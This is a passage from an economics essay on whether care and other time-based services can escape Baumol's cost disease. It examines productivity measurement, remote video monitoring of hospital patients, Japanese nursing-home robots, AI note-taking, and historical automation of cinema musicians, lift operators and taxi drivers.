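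Errors in measuring prices can make slow productivity growth appear alongside rising prices, the pattern economists look for when they test for cost disease. Statisticians know roughly how much customers spend, and they divide it into price and quantity. Suppose that spending on restaurant meals rises by 3% a year with no extra staff, that the meals get 1% better each year, and that the statisticians miss the improvement. They will record price growth one point too high and productivity growth one point too low. If they make this error in enough industries, the pattern will appear even if the true growth rates differ much less. Duernecker and colleagues also use restaurants to explain how measured productivity can fall, which happens if expensive restaurants with more staff replace cheap ones and the official figures include the extra staff but not the better meals.

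Unmeasured quality therefore weakens the evidence for stagnation, but it does not show that worker-hours per customer-hour have fallen. Staffing figures for care mostly suggest that they have not. The Australian Industry Group, an employers' body, found that Australian care output grew by 5.7% a year over a decade while the care workforce grew by 5.4%, which amounts to only about 3% more output per worker over the ten years. *What if we didn't care?*, a briefing paper on care, similarly attributes the sector's growth to workers moving from other industries and to new migrants. If some of the output figures are based on staff costs, that would explain part of the match between output and workforce. But the care workforce did grow, from 10% of Australian workers in the early 2010s to 15% by the briefing paper's figures, and any technology that greatly reduced the staff needed for each client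 would have slowed that growth.

### Medicine measured by health

The output of medical care can be measured as health gains, because patients buy care mainly to improve their health. *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, uses this measure and argues that official statistics probably understate productivity growth because they miss improvements in treatment. Ackley, Dunn and Romley (2026), in *Quantifying Productivity Growth in Medical Care*, apply a similar idea to nine health conditions over 20 years. They count gains in the length and quality of patients' lives as output and compare them with the cost of treatment.

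Adjusting for quality can turn a rise in the relative price of health care into a fall. Huetsch, Krueger and Ludwig (2026), in *The Medical Expansion, Life Expectancy, and Endogenous Directed Technical Change*, estimate that the quality-adjusted relative price of modern health goods fell by about 2.5% a year between 1940 and 2020, to about 13% of its original level. Without the adjustment, the price in their model rises in line with the official index. Official figures show the price of US health services tripling relative to other consumption since 1948, or rising about 1.5% a year, so the choice of measure makes a difference of roughly four percentage points a year.

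The result depends on a model that puts a value on longer lives, and much of what it credits to medicine may come from better drugs and procedures. The result changes very little for the staffing of timed care. For example, patients with some illness might spend five days in hospital, with nine hours of nursing a day. If a new drug gives each of them three extra years of life instead of the old drug's two, productivity measured by health rises by half, but the ward needs as many nurses as before.

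Medical progress can also save nursing time by reducing how much of it patients need. If a new operation cuts a ten-day stay to five days, nursing hours per patient fall from 90 to 45 because customer-hours halve, but each day in the ward still takes nine hours of nursing. A hospital can therefore become much more productive at treating patients without becoming any more productive at providing a day of care.

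Savings of this sort may partly explain why health spending has grown more slowly. Smith and Newhouse (2026), in *Health-Care Spending Growth Has Slowed*, found that the long rise in health care's share of national income slowed markedly from 2009 to 2019, both in the United States and across 19 rich countries. Cutler and Klarnet (2026) give five causes for the American slowdown in medical spending, including technologies that both improve health and lower cost, a healthier population, and changes in how insurers pay. Before the slowdown, technology had mostly raised spending. Smith and Newhouse attribute 35% of US spending growth from 1970 to 2019 to new medical technology and 43% to rising incomes. Their technology figure is a residual, the growth left over after they account for other causes, so it may include influences unrelated to technology.

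### Other reasons for rising prices

A service can become more expensive without being hard to automate. In the United States, health care went from less than 5% of consumer spending in 1947 to more than 20% in 2021. In *The Causal Factors Driving the Rise in U.S. Health-services Prices*, Feldman and Pretnar (2023) fitted a model of the economy to data from 1960 to 2015. In the model, the population ages, health providers can gain market power, and productivity grows at different rates in health care and elsewhere. They found that growing market concentration among health providers contributed most to the rise in relative prices. Slow productivity growth also played an important part, and ageing had little effect.

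Concentration and cost disease lead to different forecasts. A hospital group that faces little competition can charge more for the same hour of care, but its mark-up cannot grow for ever, whereas slow productivity growth keeps raising the relative price as long as it lasts. Feldman and Pretnar cite estimates by Horenstein and Santos in which the gap between price and marginal cost in health care, relative to the rest of the economy, rose sharply between the 1970s and the 1980s, then narrowed after 1990. Concentration also breaks the link between cost and price, so a dominant hospital that used cameras to halve its sitters' hours might keep the savings and leave patients' bills unchanged.

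Others blame governments for subsidising demand and restricting supply in health and education. Vincent (2026), in *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'*, a blog post about a well-known chart of diverging American prices, replies that uneven productivity growth is enough to produce the basic pattern. That argument doesn't establish that uneven productivity growth actually caused it. Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, tested the competing explanations by examining spending on American education and health care. They concluded that the Baumol effect explains the rise better than administrative bloat or regulation does.

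Regulation can cause cost disease. If the law let each nursery worker look after at most four toddlers, the nursery's productivity would stagnate even if a worker with good monitoring equipment could safely look after six. Statistics on prices and output can't show whether a service is stagnant because nobody knows how to provide it with fewer people or because the law forbids doing so.

Recent wage figures also fit Baumol's model imperfectly. In the model, pay in stagnant services rises as fast as pay elsewhere. AARP's *Sharp Rise in Home Care Prices Puts Older Adults at Risk* reports that median hourly pay across all US occupations rose by 11% from 2021 to 2025, but by more than 20% in several jobs that involve serving one person at a time and don't usually require a degree. Something other than slow productivity growth must also have raised these workers' pay, most likely a shortage of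 them. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, adds that wages alone do not account for the increase in home-care prices, and mentions growing demand and the behaviour of care agencies as other factors.

Ageing adds to demand even if it has little effect on prices. Using American household surveys, Cravino and co-authors attribute about a fifth of the rise in services' share of consumer spending between 1982 and 2016 to changes in the age of the population. Much elder care never appears in these figures, because relatives provide it without pay. In *The Costs and Benefits of Caring*, Kydland and Pretnar modelled younger people who give up time to look after infirm parents, and projected that ageing would leave US output 17% lower by 2056 than it would be if the age structure did not change. *Aging and Structural Change* (2026), which they wrote with Tonya Kydland, examines cost disease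 in an ageing economy. If the 17% projection is roughly right, saving an hour of care is worth much more than a care worker's hourly wage, because some of those hours come from people who would otherwise be doing other jobs.

### The cure announced in 2003

In 2003 the economists Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth declared in the title of a paper that Baumol's disease "has been cured". Since 1995, labour productivity had grown about as fast in American services as in the rest of the economy. If that had lasted in all services, there would be little reason to treat slow growth as permanent in any of them.

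The improvement in service productivity did not last. Duernecker and colleagues found that productivity growth in progressive services slowed, mostly after 2000. The improvement also did not reach every service. Feldman and Pretnar cite later work by Triplett and Bosworth as evidence that health-care productivity grows slowly. From 1947 to 2019, output per unit of labour grew by 2.35% a year in progressive services and 0.33% in stagnant ones. The shift of activity between industries reduced labour productivity growth by 0.48 percentage points a year from 1989 to 1999, more than in any other decade. Fast productivity growth in wholesaling or share dealing could greatly raise the average for services even if hospitals did not improve.

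### Whether slow industries stay slow

Duernecker and colleagues also compared each industry's growth in 1947–1983 with its growth in 1983–2019. Of the 37 industries, 22 stayed in the same group, 11 moved from progressive to stagnant, and only 4 moved from stagnant to progressive. Those 4 produced about 6% of the value added of services. This record suggests that slow-growing services are likely to stay that way and that faster ones may well slow down.

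An industry's past productivity growth reflects the technologies it had at the time. Baumol placed retailing in the slow sector in 1967, but its productivity grew by 2.12% a year from 1947 to 2019, slightly faster than the 2.05% of goods industries. Self-service shops let customers fetch their own purchases, and barcode scanners, larger stores and better warehousing reduced the staff needed for each sale. Some of this gain came from moving work to shoppers, who do it unpaid. Shops could also cut staff time more easily than nurseries because few shoppers came for the staff's company.

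Telephone calls are a closer parallel, since the caller pays for a stretch of time. Operators once connected calls by hand. Automatic exchanges took over that work, and people could still talk for as long as they liked. The time callers spent talking did not prevent automation, because the operator's work was a small, separable part of the service that a machine could do.

Taxis show that a history of slow productivity growth can badly mislead forecasts of automation. The industry that includes them has the worst record in the table above, with output per unit of labour falling by about 40% in 72 years. This makes sense because a conventional taxi needs one driver and usually carries one or two passengers. Driverless taxis are already in service in American cities, although a ranking of occupations by past productivity growth would have put taxi drivers among the last to be replaced by machines.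 Productivity had not grown for decades because nothing could take over the driving, and when software could, it replaced the driver for the whole trip at once.

The stagnant group also includes desk work. Productivity grew by 0.37% a year in legal services and 0.83% in computer systems design, closer to the rate in hospitals than in shops. Yet AI already speeds up both kinds of work. These statistics don't distinguish lawyers from hospital sitters, though only the sitters' output is measured in time.

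## Getting more customer time from each paid hour

A driverless taxi removes the worker from the service altogether, but a provider can also save worker-hours while keeping its workers. Each worker can serve more customers at once, or spend more of the paid day with customers and less of it on records, travel and waiting. One identity covers both:

customer-hours per worker-hour = *n* × *u*

As before, *n* is customers per worker and *u* is the contact share.

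Suppose a nurse works an eight-hour shift, sees one patient at a time (*n* = 1) and spends 40% of the shift with patients (*u* = 0.4). The nurse provides 3.2 hours of care, perhaps as eight visits of 24 minutes. If *u* rises to 0.5, the nurse provides four hours of care, or 25% more. The extra 48 minutes are enough for two more visits of the same length.

A gain like this delays cost disease. If wages rise by 2% a year, 25% more care per paid hour keeps the cost of an hour of care below its old level for about 11 years. Raising *u* from 0.4 to 1 would do so for 46 years, but *u* could then rise no further, because workers would be spending all their paid time with customers. *n* has no such limit. A concert audience can be any size, but a carer can wash only one person at a time, so the room for raising *n* depends on how often customers need a worker's undivided attention.

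### One observer, twelve patients

When staff watch patients who might fall, *n* can rise a lot because most of the time nothing happens. Gaylord Specialty Healthcare, the Connecticut hospital with the video programme, has 137 beds for long-stay patients, many of them recovering from a brain injury or stroke. A nurse who thinks a patient may fall requests one of the hospital's twelve mobile cameras, and a supervisor decides which patients need them most. A technician elsewhere in the hospital watches up to twelve patients and can talk with them through the device. If a patient starts to climb out of bed, the technician asks them to stop. If that fails, the technician sounds an alarm to call the ward staff.

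*Implementation of a Continuous Video Monitoring Program to Decrease Inpatient Falls*, which the hospital's own staff wrote, compares the 20 months before the programme with its first 20 months. Sitters spent 90% fewer hours in patients' rooms, and patients had 25% fewer falls. But the 90% doesn't include the hours of the technicians who watch the video. Keeping one technician on duty day and night takes 4.2 full-time jobs, or 14,560 hours over the 20 months. With those hours included, paid watching time fell by 39%.

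| | Before | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by sitters in the room | 28,560 | 2,800 |
| Hours worked by camera technicians | 0 | 14,560 |
| Total paid hours of watching | 28,560 | 17,360 |
| Patient-hours watched | 28,560 | about 143,800 |
| Worker-hours per patient-hour watched | 1 | 0.12 |
| Cost of sitters, technicians and equipment | $713,988 | $553,754 |
| Falls | 343 | 257 |
| Falls with injury | 29 | 27 |

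The 143,800 patient-hours combine the sitters' hours with the 5,875 days that patients spent on camera. The total is slightly too high because patients sometimes left their rooms. Even so, the hospital provided about five times as many hours of watching with fewer paid hours. On average, two patients had a sitter at any moment before the cameras were introduced, and almost ten were on camera afterwards. Worker-hours per customer-hour therefore fell by 88%, but the payroll for watching fell by much less because the hospital watched many more people. The technicians did all the watching themselves, without AI.

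The evidence on falls is weaker. There was no comparison hospital, so the cameras' share of the drop is unknown. Technicians were watching during only 27 of the 257 falls, and 157 of the others involved patients whose risk had never been high enough to qualify for a camera. The hospital's estimated saving of $3.2 million depends on valuing every avoided fall at $35,365, although the number of falls with injury hardly changed. Without that assumption, the saving is $160,234, or 22% of what the hospital had been spending.

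Other American operators report results in the same direction. Votruba's *How the North Texas VA Improved Patient Safety and Reduced Costs* describes a group of veterans' hospitals where four observers cover 48 cameras. Falls dropped by almost 20%, and watching a patient costs $3.05 an hour, compared with $26 for a sitter in the room. Gaylord's figures imply about $3.85 and $25, so the cost is believable. However, Votruba is the chief clinical officer of AvaSure, which made Gaylord's cameras, and the article gives no comparison group for the drop in falls.

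The Colorado hospital group UCHealth sends all sitter requests to a central hub, where staff choose a remote or an in-person sitter and reassess each patient every 12 hours. In-person sitting has fallen by nearly 20% since the programme launched in southern Colorado in August 2025, according to UCHealth's own article, *Centralized sitter model supports patient safety* (Allen, 2026). The article does not count the remote sitters' hours, so the net saving in paid time must be smaller. *Enhancing Patient Safety and Reducing Costs*, by Wandling and Marburger, reports 15% fewer falls over six months and 917 fewer hours of overtime in one month at their own Florida trauma centre, where AI flags risky movements for the observer.

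*Watching without walls* (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of remote sitting and found only two with a comparison group from the same period, neither of which assigned patients to cameras at random. One compared two hospitals that introduced remote monitoring with the other 11 in their American system, which did not, over some 355,000 patient visits. Falls dropped by a statistically significant amount, and falls with injury dropped by 47%, though that second result was not statistically significant. The other study, of 362 patients in an Italian hospital, reported 79% fewer falls with AI cameras that send alerts to nurses' phones.

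Across the whole review, reductions in sitter hours ranged from 10% to 91%. Only four of the ten studies that reported falls with injury found a significant reduction in them. Many hospitals have one observer watch about twelve patients every day, which is strong evidence that it can be done. The evidence that this makes patients safer comes mostly from before-and-after comparisons by the hospitals that run the programmes.

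### When two patients need help at once

An observer can watch twelve patients but can help only one at a time. Suppose each patient needs help 2% of the time, or about 29 minutes a day, independently of the others. The chance that nobody needs help at a given moment is 0.98¹², or 78.5%. The chance that exactly one patient does is 12 × 0.02 × 0.98¹¹, or 19.2%. Two or more patients therefore need help at once the remaining 2.3% of the time, or about 33 minutes a day.

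This average understates the problem patients face. When one patient needs help, there is a 20% chance that at least one of the other eleven needs it too.

| Patients per observer | Share of time when two or more need help | Chance that another patient needs help when you do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 13% |
| 12 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 24 | 8.3% | 37% |
| 48 | 25% | 61% |

Doubling either the number of patients or the time each one needs attention more than triples the time when needs overlap. If twelve patients each need attention 4% of the time, two or more need it at once 8.1% of the time. Real needs cluster, for example when patients wake up and want the toilet, so overlaps are probably more common than the table suggests. Gaylord limited each technician to twelve patients because its patients were so impulsive, and this often created a waiting list for cameras.

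The 2% is an assumption, but UCHealth's figures make it look reasonable. Its remote observers intervened more than 169,000 times in a year with an average of 120 patients on camera, or almost four times per patient per day. If each intervention lasted seven or eight minutes, they would take up 2% of the time. Many probably take less, since asking someone to lie back down is quick.

Hospitals can raise *n* further by letting observers cover for each other. If each of North Texas's four observers handled only their own twelve patients, at least one observer would face two calls at once about 9% of the time. If any observer could take any call, a patient would have to wait only when five or more of the 48 needed help at once, about 0.3% of the time. This favours large central hubs over monitoring each ward separately, and the same reasoning applies to the remote staff who help driverless cars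 that get into difficulty.

Software could reduce the attention each patient needs, for example by filtering out harmless movements. Harerimana and Mchunu describe an AI-assisted system that lets one observer follow 16 patients, though the average in practice was 9.6. Responses were less reliable when hospitals left out the observer and sent alerts straight to busy ward staff, who in one programme attended to only about half of them.

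A remote observer also cannot catch a falling patient. When talking to the patient doesn't work, someone on the ward has to go to the room, and Gaylord's 17,360 paid hours do not include that time. Remote sitting raises *n* for watching, but *n* for the help that follows stays at 1, or at a half when two people have to lift the patient.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Nursing homes also have to watch people overnight, and in Japan many use sensors to do it. The Japanese government defines care robots to include any device that senses information, makes a decision and acts on it. Monitoring robots, the most common type, alert staff when a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help. Other robots help staff lift residents or help residents walk.

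*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 Japanese nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Of these, 26% used some kind of robot and 15% used monitoring robots. Homes with robots averaged 87 staff, compared with 78 in the others, but they also had frailer residents and were more likely to have a human resources manager. After adjustment for differences like these, homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff.

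That comparison cannot show how robots affect staffing, because homes that struggle to recruit may buy robots for that reason, which would make robots appear to reduce staffing. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used subsidy plans as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a home buys robots but should not otherwise affect its staffing. Japanese prefectures subsidise care robots, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and each prefecture plans how many to subsidise. A home in a prefecture that planned one more subsidised robot for every ten homes was about four percentage points more likely to have a robot. They then compared staffing using only the differences in adoption that the subsidies explained.

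By this method's estimates, robots raised the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and total staff by 26%. The whole increase was in non-regular staff, who have flexible contracts with fewer benefits and often work part-time. The number of regular staff did not change significantly. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to say they had trouble keeping staff.

The increase is hard to believe if it means 26% more hours of work. The average home had 80 staff, so it would have hired about 21 more people. It could hardly have paid for so many extra hours, because the government sets the price of care, custodial homes were already about 97% full, and Eggleston and colleagues found no significant effect on revenue. It could, however, have replaced a few full-time workers with a larger number of part-timers. The economists raise this possibility but could not test it, because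 the survey did not record hours worked.

The estimate is also imprecise. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of staff numbers, and converting the coefficient exactly gives 29%, with a margin of error that runs from about 5% to almost 60%. The plain comparison, which put total staff about 6% higher, is near the bottom of that range. For non-regular care workers, the economists describe the effect as roughly a doubling, but the exact conversion is closer to a tripling.

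Three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, surveyed nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022 to track changes in robots and staffing for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024). Employment rose along with robot use, most strongly for non-regular care workers and monitoring robots. As robots took on a larger share of tasks such as moving residents, care workers put more of their effort into what the economists call "human touch" tasks. Homes with more robots also restrained residents less often and reported fewer pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying too long in one position.

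The employment effect in these data is much smaller than 26%. A research brief by the three economists for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that a 10% increase in robots was associated with 0.24% more staff. Doubling monitoring robots from an average of 7.7 per home was associated with about 3% more caregivers and nurses, or 1.2 people.

The two results differ partly because the 26% compares having any robots with having none in 2017, when most homes had none, while the 0.24% is for adding robots, mostly in homes that already used them. The earlier study also used the subsidies to try to isolate the effect of robots, so its estimate describes homes that bought robots because of a subsidy, which may have had more to gain than the average home. The later study measured the correlation between staffing and robots, and a home that was growing for other reasons could have bought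 robots and hired people at the same time.

The evidence on falls differs by type of robot. The Cato Institute brief links mobility robots, which help residents with physical activities, to more falls, probably because frail people tried to move about more. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), in which ITIF, another American think tank, summarises the working paper, reports 7% fewer falls at night. Both can be true, since residents do most of their walking during the day and monitoring robots matter most at night. ITIF also reports 3% fewer full-time care workers, which is consistent with a shift towards part-time contracts.

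None of these studies shows that robots reduced the worker-hours needed per resident. If the extra staff worked as many hours as existing staff, the homes used more labour per resident than before. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often. The homes may have used this time for other care instead of cutting staff, though the law would have allowed many of them to cut. Japan requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and custodial homes averaged one for every 1.2.

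### Minutes saved on notes

Keeping records takes up much of a clinician's day, and AI can take over some of the writing. Software called an ambient scribe records and transcribes the conversation between clinician and patient, then drafts a note, which the clinician corrects and signs. The patient still gets the whole visit, so this could raise *u* without changing *n*.

Whether it does depends on what happens to the time saved. In the example of the nurse with eight visits a day, saving 48 minutes could lead to three results:

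- The nurse sees ten patients instead of eight. *u* rises to 0.5, and each patient takes a fifth less paid time.
- The nurse sees the same eight patients for 30 minutes each. *u* also rises to 0.5, but the hospital needs as many nurses as before.
- The nurse finishes 48 minutes earlier. If the hospital pays for 48 minutes less, *u* rises to 0.44. If the nurse used to write those notes unpaid in the evening, paid hours stay the same and so does *u*.

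Only the first reduces the number of nurses a hospital needs for a given number of patients, while the second improves the service and the third improves the job.

Small savings are also hard to turn into visits. Suppose the nurse spends a fifth of the shift, or 96 minutes, on notes. Software that cut this by a tenth would save less than ten minutes across eight patients, too little for another 24-minute visit. The nurse would more likely use the time to catch up or talk a little longer with patients. If all of it went to patients, *u* would rise from 0.4 to 0.42. Reaching 0.5 through notes alone would mean halving the time spent on them, including time checking what the software wrote.

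Eggleston and colleagues cite two randomised trials of ambient AI published in December 2025. Afshar and colleagues designed one of them to improve clinicians' well-being. Clinicians who feel better may stay in the job longer, but well-being can improve with no change in *u*. To settle the staffing question, a trial would have to measure patients seen, minutes per visit and paid hours, as well as time spent writing. Without those measurements, a forecast should treat AI note-taking as a possible gain in contact time and not convert minutes of saved typing directly into jobs.

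Hospitals can also raise bedside nurses' contact share by giving their paperwork to someone else. At UCHealth, a team of remote nurses completed 80,000 admissions in the 2026 fiscal year. If a remote nurse takes as long over an admission as a bedside nurse would have, the bedside nurse has more time for patients, but the hospital pays for the same total hours. A higher *u* for one group of workers saves paid hours only if *u* also rises for the staff as a whole.

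### Whether serving more people is just worse care

Economists who study care object that a rise in *n* is just a drop in quality. If customers are buying a worker's attention, four patients who share a sitter each get a quarter of it. Counting customer-hours would show a fourfold rise in productivity, even though the hospital had only divided the same attention among more people. Baumol expressed the same worry when he remarked that people judge teaching by class size.

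The objection is right about services that use up the worker's attention. A carer who feeds two people at once feeds each more slowly, and a person in a group of four gets less of the worker's attention than in a one-to-one conversation. The objection is much weaker for watching, because watching one patient doesn't make another less safe until both need help at once. In the example above, with twelve patients per observer, that overlap occurred 2.3% of the time. Quality does fall, but by far less than the twelvefold rise in *n*.

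Whether cameras reduce the attention a patient gets also depends on what the patient would have had without them. At Gaylord, an average of two patients had a sitter before the cameras were introduced, and almost ten were on camera afterwards. Most of those ten would probably have had nobody watching them otherwise. Only the patients who would once have had a sitter in the room got less attention than before, and the hospital moved just five of its 448 camera patients back to one-to-one sitting because they needed it.

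One-to-one sitting is also not as good as its staffing suggests. Harerimana and Mchunu cite an earlier review by Greeley and colleagues, which found only very weak evidence that sitters in the room reduce falls, but better evidence that video monitoring cuts the use of sitters without increasing falls. Handley and colleagues observed that staff in English hospitals who watch patients with dementia rarely use the time to get to know them.

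Falls are an incomplete measure of quality, however. A frightened patient may want company as well as safety, and a camera offers little company. Of the 29 discharged patients who told Gaylord they had been on camera, 15 described the experience as positive and 12 did not. Some objected to the loss of privacy or to the technician telling them what to do. The sample is tiny, and many of the patients with the most serious brain injuries probably could not reply. Some technicians grew attached to the people they watched but found it hard to make the contact feel human through a speaker. In another hospital that Harerimana and Mchunu cover, only 13% of staff thought video was as good as a sitter in the room.

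A fair test therefore compares the worker-hours saved with more than one measure of how customers fared. In the Japanese homes, pressure ulcers and the use of restraints fell as robots increased, which suggests that staff were not neglecting residents. But homes with robots also tended to be better managed, so the robots may not explain all of the improvement.

Raising *u* can also harm quality by leaving fewer staff free to respond to urgent calls. A nurse who is writing notes can get up when an alarm sounds, but one who is washing a patient cannot. If three nurses on a ward each spend 40% of their time with patients, all three are with patients at once about 6% of the time. If AI takes over their notes and they spend 50% of their time with patients, that rises to 12.5%. Patients get more planned care, but a technician monitoring them remotely is about twice as likely to find nobody free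 when calling for help.

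## Machines that take the attendant's place

Some machines do the attendant's job themselves, whereas a technician who watches twelve patients on camera still spends the whole shift watching. The film, lift ride or taxi trip takes the customer just as long, but no paid worker spends that time with them. People still make the machine, maintain it and step in when it gets stuck, but one worker can serve hundreds of customers, so the service needs very few worker-hours per customer-hour.

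How soon a machine takes an attendant's place depends largely on what it has to do physically. Playing a recording is easy, moving a lift is a little harder, driving through a city took decades of research, and washing a frail person is harder still.

### Cinema musicians

Cinemas employed many musicians to accompany silent films. *The Birth of the Talkies* cites a US government estimate that American cinemas employed about 20,000 musicians in 1928 and that 9,885 of them lost their jobs in the two years when sound film grew fastest. By the end of 1931 more than 80% were out of work, according to Black Gate's blog post *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018), which would leave fewer than 4,000 still employed.

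The audience still heard music for the length of the film. Suppose 40 studio musicians spend a 40-hour week recording a score, for a total of 1,600 worker-hours, and cinemas show the film 10,000 times. Each showing then uses about ten minutes of one musician's time. A ten-piece band that plays live for two hours uses 20 worker-hours, or 125 times as much.

Once the technology worked, cinema musicians lost their jobs quickly. Warner Bros. introduced its Vitaphone sound system to Manhattan audiences in 1926, and most of the jobs were gone five years later. Companies had been selling recordings since the 1890s, but cinemas went on hiring musicians because they needed sound that stayed in step with the picture and was loud enough to fill a hall. Recording alone was therefore not enough to displace the musicians, although Brooks (1997), reviewing a history of musicians and recorded sound, calls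 technological unemployment an inevitable consequence of Edison's invention. Once suitable sound systems existed, the main delay was installing them. Time reported that about 2,000 American cinemas already had the equipment when the crisis among musicians became acute.

Organised resistance to mechanical music seems to have made little difference. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians launched a newspaper campaign urging the public to demand live music. Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* puts its cost at more than $500,000, and Black Gate at $1.1 million by the end of 1931. A Montana newspaper replied that people would keep choosing mechanical music because it was cheaper and reached isolated places. In 1937 the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, tried a campaign against RKO, which had 28 cinemas in the city. According to the branch, the national union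 vehemently opposed its proposals to restrict mechanised music.

Cinema had also created many of these jobs only a generation earlier. Izod suggests in *Screen Tests* that British cinemas may have hired musicians whom the shrinking music halls no longer needed. This helped them for a while, but their new jobs were easier to automate than the old ones because cinema audiences had come for the film.

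### Live music after recording

Baumol, who considered the mass media close substitutes for live performance, believed in 1967 that the number of theatre productions was falling. Live music has survived, although live accompaniment in cinemas nearly disappeared. Live Nation, the largest concert promoter, counted about 98 million concertgoers in 2019 and 151 million in 2024, although some of that growth came from buying other promoters.

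Concerts also became more expensive, as the theory of cost disease predicts. The economist Alan Krueger found that the average price of an American concert ticket rose by 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17%. Ordinary wage growth over seven years cannot explain so large a rise. Krueger argued that musicians used to keep tickets cheap to promote their records, and had less reason to once people could copy music for free.

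Larger audiences do not necessarily mean more work for musicians. Amplification and video screens let one band play to 60,000 people, who might otherwise have heard many smaller bands. Attendance figures show that people still want live music, partly because they like to see human performers, but it may employ fewer musicians per listener than it did before recording.

### Lift operators

Early lifts needed a skilled attendant, who controlled the speed, stopped level with each floor and worked the doors. Passengers now press a button, which takes no more effort than telling an attendant the floor. Automatic lifts therefore shifted almost no work to passengers, unlike supermarkets, which shifted a considerable amount to their customers.

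The economist James Bessen compared the 270 occupations listed in the 1950 US census with those that existed about sixty years later. Quartz reported that automation had eliminated only one of them, lift operator. The census had counted tens of thousands of lift operators. According to Fox News and Quartz, another 32 occupations, such as boarding-house keeper, disappeared because demand for them fell, and five, such as telegraph operator, because their technology became obsolete.

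Accounts differ on how long lift operators' jobs outlasted the technology that could replace them. Fox News, citing NPR, dates the automatic lift to 1900 and says Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one. The Health Care Blog dates push buttons to 1892, electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and the first lift without an operator to 1950. By those dates, engineers were still developing the technology for most of the fifty years, so public unease cannot explain the whole delay. Labour disputes probably helped to end it. In 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators and other building staff made it hard for office workers to reach their desks, which gave building owners a new reason to buy automatic lifts.

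Bessen's result counts only occupations that vanished entirely, so it is less reassuring for other occupations than it sounds and of little use for forecasting displacement. An occupation that lost 95% of its jobs would still count as a survivor. Cinema musicians do not appear in the count, partly because they lost their jobs before 1950 and partly because the census groups all musicians together.

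### Driverless taxis in 2026

Alphabet's Waymo runs the largest American driverless taxi service. In October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars in 15 cities and provided more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla overtook it in Austin for one week that month, but Waymo still drove seven times as many miles nationwide (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). The worldwide fleet of commercial driverless taxis, most of them in China and the United States, more than doubled in 2025 to about 8,000.

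Waymo's weekly rides quadrupled in 2025 but grew by little more than a quarter between February 2026, when there were about 400,000, and October. Quartz (2026) reported that the company expected to provide more than a million a week by the end of 2026, a target it will probably miss.

Driverless taxis have taken a noticeable share of the market where they have run longest. The research firm YipitData estimates that they account for 15% of bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so about six years later most passengers there still had a human driver, whereas sound film replaced most cinema musicians in less time.

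Part of the reason is how many jobs each machine replaces. One sound system replaced a cinema's whole band at every showing. Waymo gives half a million rides a week, or about 125 per car. At two trips an hour, a human driver would need about 62 hours to give that many, which is about one and a half full-time jobs. An operator therefore has to buy a sensor-equipped car for every one or two drivers it replaces. Waymo's service does the work of about 6,000 full-time drivers, assuming that its passengers would all have taken human-driven cars. London alone has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, as it reportedly plans, and keeps each as busy, it will do the work of about 31,000 drivers.

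### The workers behind the car

A driverless car can request help from a remote assistant when its software cannot resolve a situation. Waymo says its assistants advise the car but do not control it. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, although some cars are always parked or charging. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. A driver who completes two trips an hour spends 30 minutes on each.

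Assistants may have time to spare. Hubbard's analysis of California data found 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 at which the remote team helped a car, about 73 an hour or four for every 100 rides. Even if Waymo had hired no more assistants since February, each would have handled only one or two such stops an hour across its American cities. But assistants may do other work that these figures leave out, and Waymo needs enough of them for the busiest hours, so the ratio cannot rise as far as the average suggests.

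Besides giving remote assistance, people still clean, charge and repair the cars, go out to vehicles that have broken down, and answer passengers' questions. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises a 2024 model by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, which estimates that replacing traditional taxis with driverless ones would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. If hours fell in the same proportion, the 30 minutes per trip would become 7 to 13, several times what the remote assistants alone need. This projection depends on assumptions about staffing.

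*Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes people who used to drive for the ride-hailing company Lyft and now clean and service Waymo's cars. But the model implies there would be work for at most 43 of every 100 frontline workers, and some of it needs technical skills or is far from where drivers live.

A law could also change the ratio. In February, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how often humans intervene and where the remote staff work. His office says he is preparing legislation to strictly limit the use of remote operators. If a law capped the number of cars each assistant could cover, the service would need more worker-hours per ride, however good the driving software became.

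### Fares and empty miles

Passengers do not yet pay less for a ride without a driver. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that the price-comparison app Obi found average San Francisco Bay Area fares of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. Waymo's cars also took longer to arrive. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* also finds driverless rides more expensive than other ride-hailing in the United States and China, although the gap has narrowed.

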